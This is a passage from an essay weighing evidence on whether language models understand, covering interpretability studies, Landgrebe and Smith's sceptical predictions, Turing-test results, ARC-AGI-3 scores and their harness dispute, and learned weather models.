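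Gurnee and colleagues compare their findings to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a plan about where to go shopping, which a person can describe and reason with, unlike the adjustments that keep her upright. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the discovery a landmark. They think that being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace, so a machine could in principle be conscious.

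Dehaene and Naccache nevertheless list important ways in which Claude differs from a person. It has no body, no lasting memory for events and no activity that sustains itself without input. In the brain, information enters the workspace abruptly, all or nothing. Later tests found something similar in Claude, whose middle layers usually settled on one country name when given an artificial mixture of two. Dehaene and Naccache still don't consider this similarity fully demonstrated.

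For someone who thinks that comprehension is a conscious grasp, the findings matter only if global workspace theory is right about consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. When they removed lens directions while a model described its own stream of consciousness, its language became more mechanical. The same thing happened when it described somebody opening a letter, so the removed directions seem to support vivid descriptions of experience in general.

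### Orbits without gravity

Freeborn points out that people react to these systems in two contradictory ways. They ask how a system could do so well without understanding anything, and how it could fail at something so simple if it understood anything. Three studies from 2025 support the second reaction.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately, even in systems outside its training data. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. If its predictions had been based on Newton's law of gravity, it should have needed few examples to learn this.

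The model predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a meaningless expression instead of an inverse-square law, and different samples of solar systems led to different expressions. General-purpose language models also failed to apply the right law when they had to infer forces from examples, although their training texts must have contained Newton's law many times.

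This is good evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee a general model, but weaker evidence that the network understood nothing about orbits. Kepler described orbits as ellipses and died decades before Newton published the law of gravity. A network that predicted orbits without representing forces might be more like him than like Tycho Brahe, who recorded the planets' positions. Researchers would need a different experiment to find out, one that looks for ellipses or something equivalent in the network's activations.

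Vafa and colleagues also trained an Othello network further to output the whole board, and it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same next moves as the right one. This result is compatible with the earlier probes, which read the board almost perfectly. A probe tests whether the information is present, while Vafa and colleagues tested which information a network relies on most readily when it learns a new task. The Othello network can contain the whole board and still organize its predictions around the legal next moves, because its training rewarded only those.

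### Definitions without use

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, is named after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. It argues that a few exam questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of familiar ways. For example, someone who can define a haiku can nearly always recognize one. If a model can go wrong in ways that no person would, passing the same exam shows much less about its understanding.

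The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit an example of it, and they often misjudged whether something was an example. In one case, GPT-4o explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem rhyme, filled a gap in such a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

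The study covered only the models' outputs, so it does not show what was inside them. The swap from Spanish to French suggests that describing something and doing it may depend on different mechanisms. Rhyme may also be unusually hard for a system that processes tokens instead of sounds. All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. The point about examinations does not depend on those rates, and it is a reason not to credit a model with understanding just because it gives a good definition.

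### The same picture from different networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues directly compared unified and fractured representations using small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs the brightness there. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then used ordinary training to produce other networks that drew practically the same pictures.

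One of the pictures was a skull. In the network from Picbreeder, changing a single weight could make the skull wink or open and close its mouth, while the rest of the face stayed intact. In the network from ordinary training, changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways that didn't match any part of a face. That network drew both halves of the skull but showed no internal sign of representing their symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured, entangled representation, and suspect that large models have the same defect.

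The two networks differ internally but produce indistinguishable pictures, which supports the functionalist view that internal structure matters as well as output. But these networks are tiny, and each had to produce only one picture. A language model has to reuse what it learns across an enormous range of texts, which may favour more unified representations. The results for France and China suggest that language models sometimes form such representations.

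The experiment gives little support to the idea that networks are the wrong kind of system for unified representation. Like the other networks, the Picbreeder networks have fixed weights and follow fixed rules, so they too are complicated but not complex. They differed from the others in how people and programs had arrived at their weights.

### What a sceptic can accept

Measured against the four requirements, the results are roughly these:

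| Finding | Structure present | Structure used | Works in new cases | Serves many purposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Yes, for sums modulo 113 | No |
| Othello boards | Yes | Yes | Yes, even for impossible boards | Doubtful |
| Dallas and Austin | Yes | Yes | In the cases traced | Not established |
| Swapped concepts | Yes | Yes, but not in every task | Often | In part |
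| Orbits | Not for forces | Not for forces | New orbits, but not forces | No |
| Misapplied definitions | Not examined | Not examined | Often not | Evidence against |
| Skull from ordinary training | Fractured | Yes, in a fractured form | Not tested | Evidence against |

The evidence is strongest for the first two requirements. Many networks contain structure that mirrors their subject and use it to produce answers. There is much less evidence for the last requirement, that a large model draws on the same structure whenever it would be relevant.

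Someone who denies that computation can carry meaning can accept every result in the table. Searle and Bishop, for example, have never claimed that a program must lack internal structure. Searle could call the state for "spider" one more symbol in the Chinese room, and Bishop could object that nobody experiences it.

Landgrebe and Smith can accept most of it too. They already describe language models as implicit mathematics with billions of parameters, and clock arithmetic and Othello both have fixed rules. They would find it harder to maintain that a network learns from text only which words tend to go together. When swapping "spider" for "ant" in the network's internal state changes the output from 8 to 6, that state behaves more like a representation of which animal the sentence is about than a record of neighbouring words. They can still call this syntax, but they would then be using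 the word to cover much of what other people mean by an internal model.

Nanda and colleagues can describe almost everything their network does with a few formulas, so it is an unusually clear example of a system that is complicated but not complex. Yet it has a compact model of its small subject and uses that model to answer questions that were not in its training data. The findings are most difficult to reconcile with the view that comprehension requires an internal model and that only a complex system can have one.

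## Have the sceptics' predictions held up?

If the argument from complex systems is right, machines will keep failing at certain things. Landgrebe and Smith have named several of them:

- In their 2023 book, Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines will not master human language and that "conversation machines are doomed to fail". In 2024 they added that a chatbot can react to what people type but cannot keep up a conversation that meets demanding psychological needs.
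- The book also says that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general cognitive performance of a crow.
- In 2024 they wrote that general AI would have to respond to new situations, whereas ChatGPT can respond only to prompts about the contents of its training material. In 2026 they predicted that models would fail on token sequences absent from that material, provided testers kept renewing the tests.
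- They also denied in 2024 that language models create anything truly new, since the models only compute the likeliest continuation of a text.
- They gave two everyday examples of tasks that no machine could manage: looking after young children in a playground, and answering a heckler with a witty riposte.

### Five minutes of conversation

In the test that Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is the person. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this test with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits volunteers for research. The interrogator held both conversations side by side for five minutes. The 1,023 games that the researchers analysed had a median length of eight messages.

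| System | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with a persona over the real person significantly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. The persona was a set of instructions to write like an introverted 19-year-old who is into internet culture, keep most replies under five words, and avoid showing wide knowledge.

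This counts against the prediction that conversation machines are doomed to fail, at least for short conversations between strangers. It also weakens the argument that training data can never cover conversation. Even eight messages allow far more conversations than any training text could contain, so GPT-4.5's training data almost certainly included none of these.

The study is much weaker evidence of comprehension. The persona was a paragraph about slang and punctuation. It doubled how often interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human, but it can hardly have doubled the model's understanding. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were often right when they judged a witness human for not knowing something they expected a machine to know. Some took ELIZA for the human because its replies were rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that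 the test measures how humanlike a system seems and is not a direct test of intelligence.

The result also depends on the interrogator. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) distinguishes credulous judges, who have a friendly chat, from incredulous ones, who know what they think intelligence requires and probe for it. He thinks language models have convinced the first group but generally not the second. The 2025 results fit this, since interrogators did best when they said something bizarre or tried a standard trick for making a model ignore its instructions.

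A five-minute chat does not test Landgrebe and Smith's later, narrower prediction about psychologically demanding conversations. But they would have to say beforehand which conversations are demanding. Otherwise they could dismiss any conversation that goes well as easy.

### Games without instructions

Their prediction about renewed tests is easier to check, because the ARC Prize Foundation released a new set of tests in 2025 and another in 2026. The foundation builds puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI systems. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest set, which consists of 135 small games, 110 of them private.

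The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games use ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it without having seen it before.

The score depends on how few actions a player needs. If people typically finish a level in *h* actions and the AI system takes *a*, it earns about

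(h/a)²

for that level. Twice as many actions as people need earn 25%, and four times as many earn about 6%. Later levels count for more. A low score can therefore mean that a system solves many levels clumsily or that it solves hardly any.

When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so the prediction held for a while. The Decoder reported that the record had reached 7.8% by July and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then raised it to 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's new model.

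The same announcement contains a second score, 99.9%, which caused an argument. The two scores come from different harnesses, the programs that pass the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model using it carries forward only the notes it has written. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to compress long histories.

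TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. It also criticizes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and an earlier OpenAI model's 7.8%, because the earlier model used the Standard harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objects that rival developers have no access to the adapter.

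OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra appeared, describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. With retained reasoning and compression, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, told The Decoder that such settings are fair if a company did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all its customers. He acknowledged that scores from different settings may not be comparable.

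The adapter seems to improve the model's memory without giving it the solutions. A chess player who lost her train of thought after every move and had to rely on her notes would also play worse, but we would not conclude that she didn't understand chess. Some harnesses, however, do contain a strategy for particular games. One of them raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on the kind of game it was designed for, but left it at 0% on a different game. So 62.7% is the better figure for comparing companies, and 99.9% is the better guide to what Astra can do when it keeps its reasoning.

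In the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In the Standard harness, it invented a compact notation for recording where the objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. Earlier experiments showed that a model's description of its own working can be false, but Astra's later moves depended on these notes, so a wrong rule in them would probably have led to wrong moves. The notes are therefore some evidence of an internal model of the game, although only experiments on the network itself could show how it uses the notes.

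Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% by December, again with the adapter. He also reports that the team Tufa Labs won the foundation's separate competition on these games with 72.56%. The second result is weaker evidence of general ability, since people enter a competition with systems built for it.

### Would this satisfy a crow?

Landgrebe and Smith have a good reply to these scores. ARC Prize itself says that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, do not represent the open-endedness of the real world, and do not show that Astra has general intelligence. In Landgrebe and Smith's terms, each game is a logic system, and they had already accepted in their book that machine learning can beat people in "completely rule-determined confined settings" such as abstract games.

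But in the book, Landgrebe and Smith explained this using AlphaGo, whose engineers had supplied carefully packaged examples of play. They stressed that the software could not find such examples for itself. In a private ARC-AGI-3 game, nobody supplies examples, so the model has to gather its own by trying things out. Astra therefore did something that the book's account of AlphaGo does not cover, though still within fixed rules.

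They could add that Astra's use of trial and error disqualifies it. In 2024 they endorsed a definition by the philosopher Max Scheler, on which an intelligent being deals with a new situation suddenly and without trial and error. This definition is too strict to be useful here, because it would also exclude people, who explore these games before they understand them.

The prediction about the crow is harder to assess. The games need a sense of objects and basic physics, which crows presumably have, but they remove much of what makes a crow's life difficult. The grid is easy to read, and nothing moves until the player acts, whereas a crow has to recognize food in bad light and escape predators in time. The prediction stands, partly because success at these games and at conversation does not show that any machine can cope with all this, and partly because nobody has listed what a machine would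 have to do to equal a crow. A model that can write programs but cannot find a worm is ahead of a crow in some ways and behind in others, and the word "general" does not specify how to weigh them.

### New mathematics

A proof that nobody had found before would clearly be something new. OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s about networks of points and lines. The corners and edges of a cube form such a network. Each face is bordered by a closed loop of edges, and every edge belongs to exactly two of these loops. The conjecture says that such a collection of loops exists for every finite network that has no bridge, meaning a line whose removal would cut one part of the network off from another.

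OpenAI also says that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and has helped to solve others that had long been open. A program can mark the benchmark problems because their answers are known. To check a new theorem, mathematicians have to read the proof, or someone has to translate it into a formal language in which a program can verify every step. OpenAI's announcement alone is therefore not enough to establish the claim about the conjecture.

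If the proof is correct, it would be difficult to maintain that language models produce nothing new. A proof may be a likely continuation of the text before it, in the sense that the model gave each token a reasonable probability, and still be one that nobody had written before.

Landgrebe and Smith answered in 2024 that people are responsible for what machine learning produces, just as people were responsible for building Cologne Cathedral. But the builders of a cathedral work from a plan of it, whereas the engineers who trained the model did not have the proof. And if a student proves a theorem, it is no less new even if her teachers deserve thanks. Who gets the credit does not affect whether a machine can produce new mathematics.

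Producing a proof does not show that the model understood it. Trying every possible proof would take no understanding, but no real machine could find a long proof that way, so a successful model must have had some way of telling promising steps from useless ones. We cannot tell from the finished proof whether this ability resembles a mathematician's grasp of the subject.

### Forecasting the weather

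Landgrebe and Smith compared language models to weather forecasts, describing both as partial emulations of complex systems. The comparison has become more interesting since then, because some of the best forecasts now come from neural networks.

A traditional forecasting program divides the atmosphere into cells and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. A learned model trains on decades of past weather. It uses the present state of the atmosphere to predict the state a few hours later, then uses that prediction to make the next one. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast was more accurate than the European weather centre's main physics-based model on about 90% of the measures its developers compared, and it produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute. In 2025, the European centre began running its own learned model alongside the physics-based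 one.

Chaos still limits learned weather models. They start from the same imperfect observations as physics-based models, and small errors in that starting state grow until, after roughly two weeks, nobody can predict a given day's weather in detail. Learned models also depend on the older method, because their training records come largely from physics-based programs that fill the gaps between measurements. In a heatwave hotter than any in those records, a learned model has no similar case to draw on, whereas the equations of physics still apply.

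Still, everyone in this debate agrees that the weather is complex, and a model trained on weather records rivals the equations. So a system's complexity does not imply that a network will fail to learn enough about it to be useful. Landgrebe and Smith are right that the result is only partial, but every forecaster's knowledge of the weather is partial too.

### What success leaves open

A sceptic can accept all these results and still say that they show performance, not comprehension, partly because the models may have seen similar problems in training. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a case involving the foundation's earlier puzzles, in which each colour has a number. Google's Gemini 3 matched the numbers to the right colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. Evidently its training data had included such puzzles. The foundation suspects that developers,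 deliberately or not, trained models on very large numbers of similar puzzles, which a program can generate and mark automatically.

The private games in the new set differ from the public ones by design, so practice on similar games is less likely to explain Astra's score. Outsiders cannot rule it out, because they cannot inspect everything the model trained on. But if practice on thousands of games teaches a system how to explore one it has never seen, the system has learned something general. People also bring years of practice with objects and puzzles to a new game.

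The uneven record gives the sceptic more support. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that models with long chains of reasoning do well where they have enough knowledge of a subject and get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Games and mathematics provide such feedback, but supervising a playground does not, because nobody can mark a decision about two quarrelling children as simply correct. The most impressive successes of 2026 therefore come from the areas where we would expect training to work best, and they are weaker evidence about the tasks that Landgrebe and Smith chose as examples. Rapaport, who is far more optimistic about AI, also warns that language models' answers are not yet trustworthy.

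Another reply is that people who call these successes "understanding" have changed the meaning of the word. Turing predicted a similar change by the end of the twentieth century, when people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Rapaport points out that the meanings of words often widen in this way. "Computer" once meant a person who calculated, and it now covers machines too. But people also call phones "smart" without believing that they are.

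Using a word more widely does no harm if the new use keeps what mattered about the old one. Aeroplanes fly even though they don't flap their wings, because they stay up and get somewhere. With "understand", people disagree about what mattered. Those who cared about coping with new cases can fairly easily apply the word to Astra's play, while those who meant a conscious grasp will think that using it this way is talking about a different subject.

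### What could count against either side?

Landgrebe and Smith's argument about observers implies that no performance could show that a machine understands, since its symbols would have meaning only for us. The argument could still be right, because philosophers do not settle claims about meaning by counting test results. But sceptics often overlook that if they rule out machines' successes as evidence, they cannot cite machines' failures in support of their view.

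A small calculation shows why. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a certain model does or does not comprehend games. She expects a model that comprehends to pass a test 90% of the time, and one that does not to pass 30% of the time. If the model fails, the probability that it comprehends falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 12.5%.

If the model passes, the probability rises to 75%. Now suppose she decides that a model without comprehension would pass just as often as one with it, 90% of the time. Then neither passing nor failing changes her opinion. She cannot lower the probability to 12.5% when the model fails but refuse to raise it to 75% when the model passes. So Landgrebe and Smith can cite invented journal articles as evidence that language models do not understand, or treat all output as irrelevant, but not both.

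Landgrebe and Smith's other claims are easier to test. A predictive model of a brain would refute their premise that nobody can build one, and a machine that looked after children well for a year would refute one of their predictions. Even their claim that nobody can model consciousness mathematically can be tested indirectly. It would be refuted if scientists found a mathematical theory that reliably predicted, from brain activity alone, what people experience. If that theory then classified some network as conscious, Landgrebe and Smith could not reject the result without a reason to trust the theory about people but not about the network.

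The functionalists' general claim, that rich enough representations could amount to understanding, is no easier to refute than the sceptics', because whenever a model fails, functionalists can answer that its representations were not rich enough. Rapaport at least says he would be wrong about AI if someone showed that some essential aspect of cognition is not computable. He finds no generally accepted argument that shows this, except possibly for conscious experience, which is also where sceptics feel most secure.

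Claims about particular systems, however, can be tested. If a functionalist says that a model comprehends arches, she should expect it to handle a flatter arch and to change its answer when researchers alter its internal representation of height. If it does neither, she should withdraw the claim. She should not blame the wording of the question for every failure while crediting the model's understanding for every success.

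Rapaport thinks that a judge needs only the output, since we do not inspect people's neurons before we call them intelligent. He thinks that "donkey work", as Turing called it, would be enough if it let a machine meet every reasonable criterion. Other functionalists would want to look inside, because of cases like Block's lookup table. In practice they disagree less than it seems, because a table cannot contain the answers to a game that its makers have never seen. Success on enough unfamiliar games is therefore good evidence of some more compact internal structure. It is poor evidence about what that structure is, and no evidence about experience for anyone who thinks that an unconscious system would do equally well.

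One experiment could produce evidence against either side. Landgrebe and Smith say that the patterns on a playground can change at any moment, and that machines cannot cope with this. Researchers could build games whose rules change without warning halfway through, replace the games often, and compare models with people who are also new to them. If models adapted as well as people did, Landgrebe and Smith would have to give up their claim about what machines can do, or explain why these changes were not the kind they meant. If models kept failing, however large they became, functionalists would have to explain why training never produced the representations they expected.
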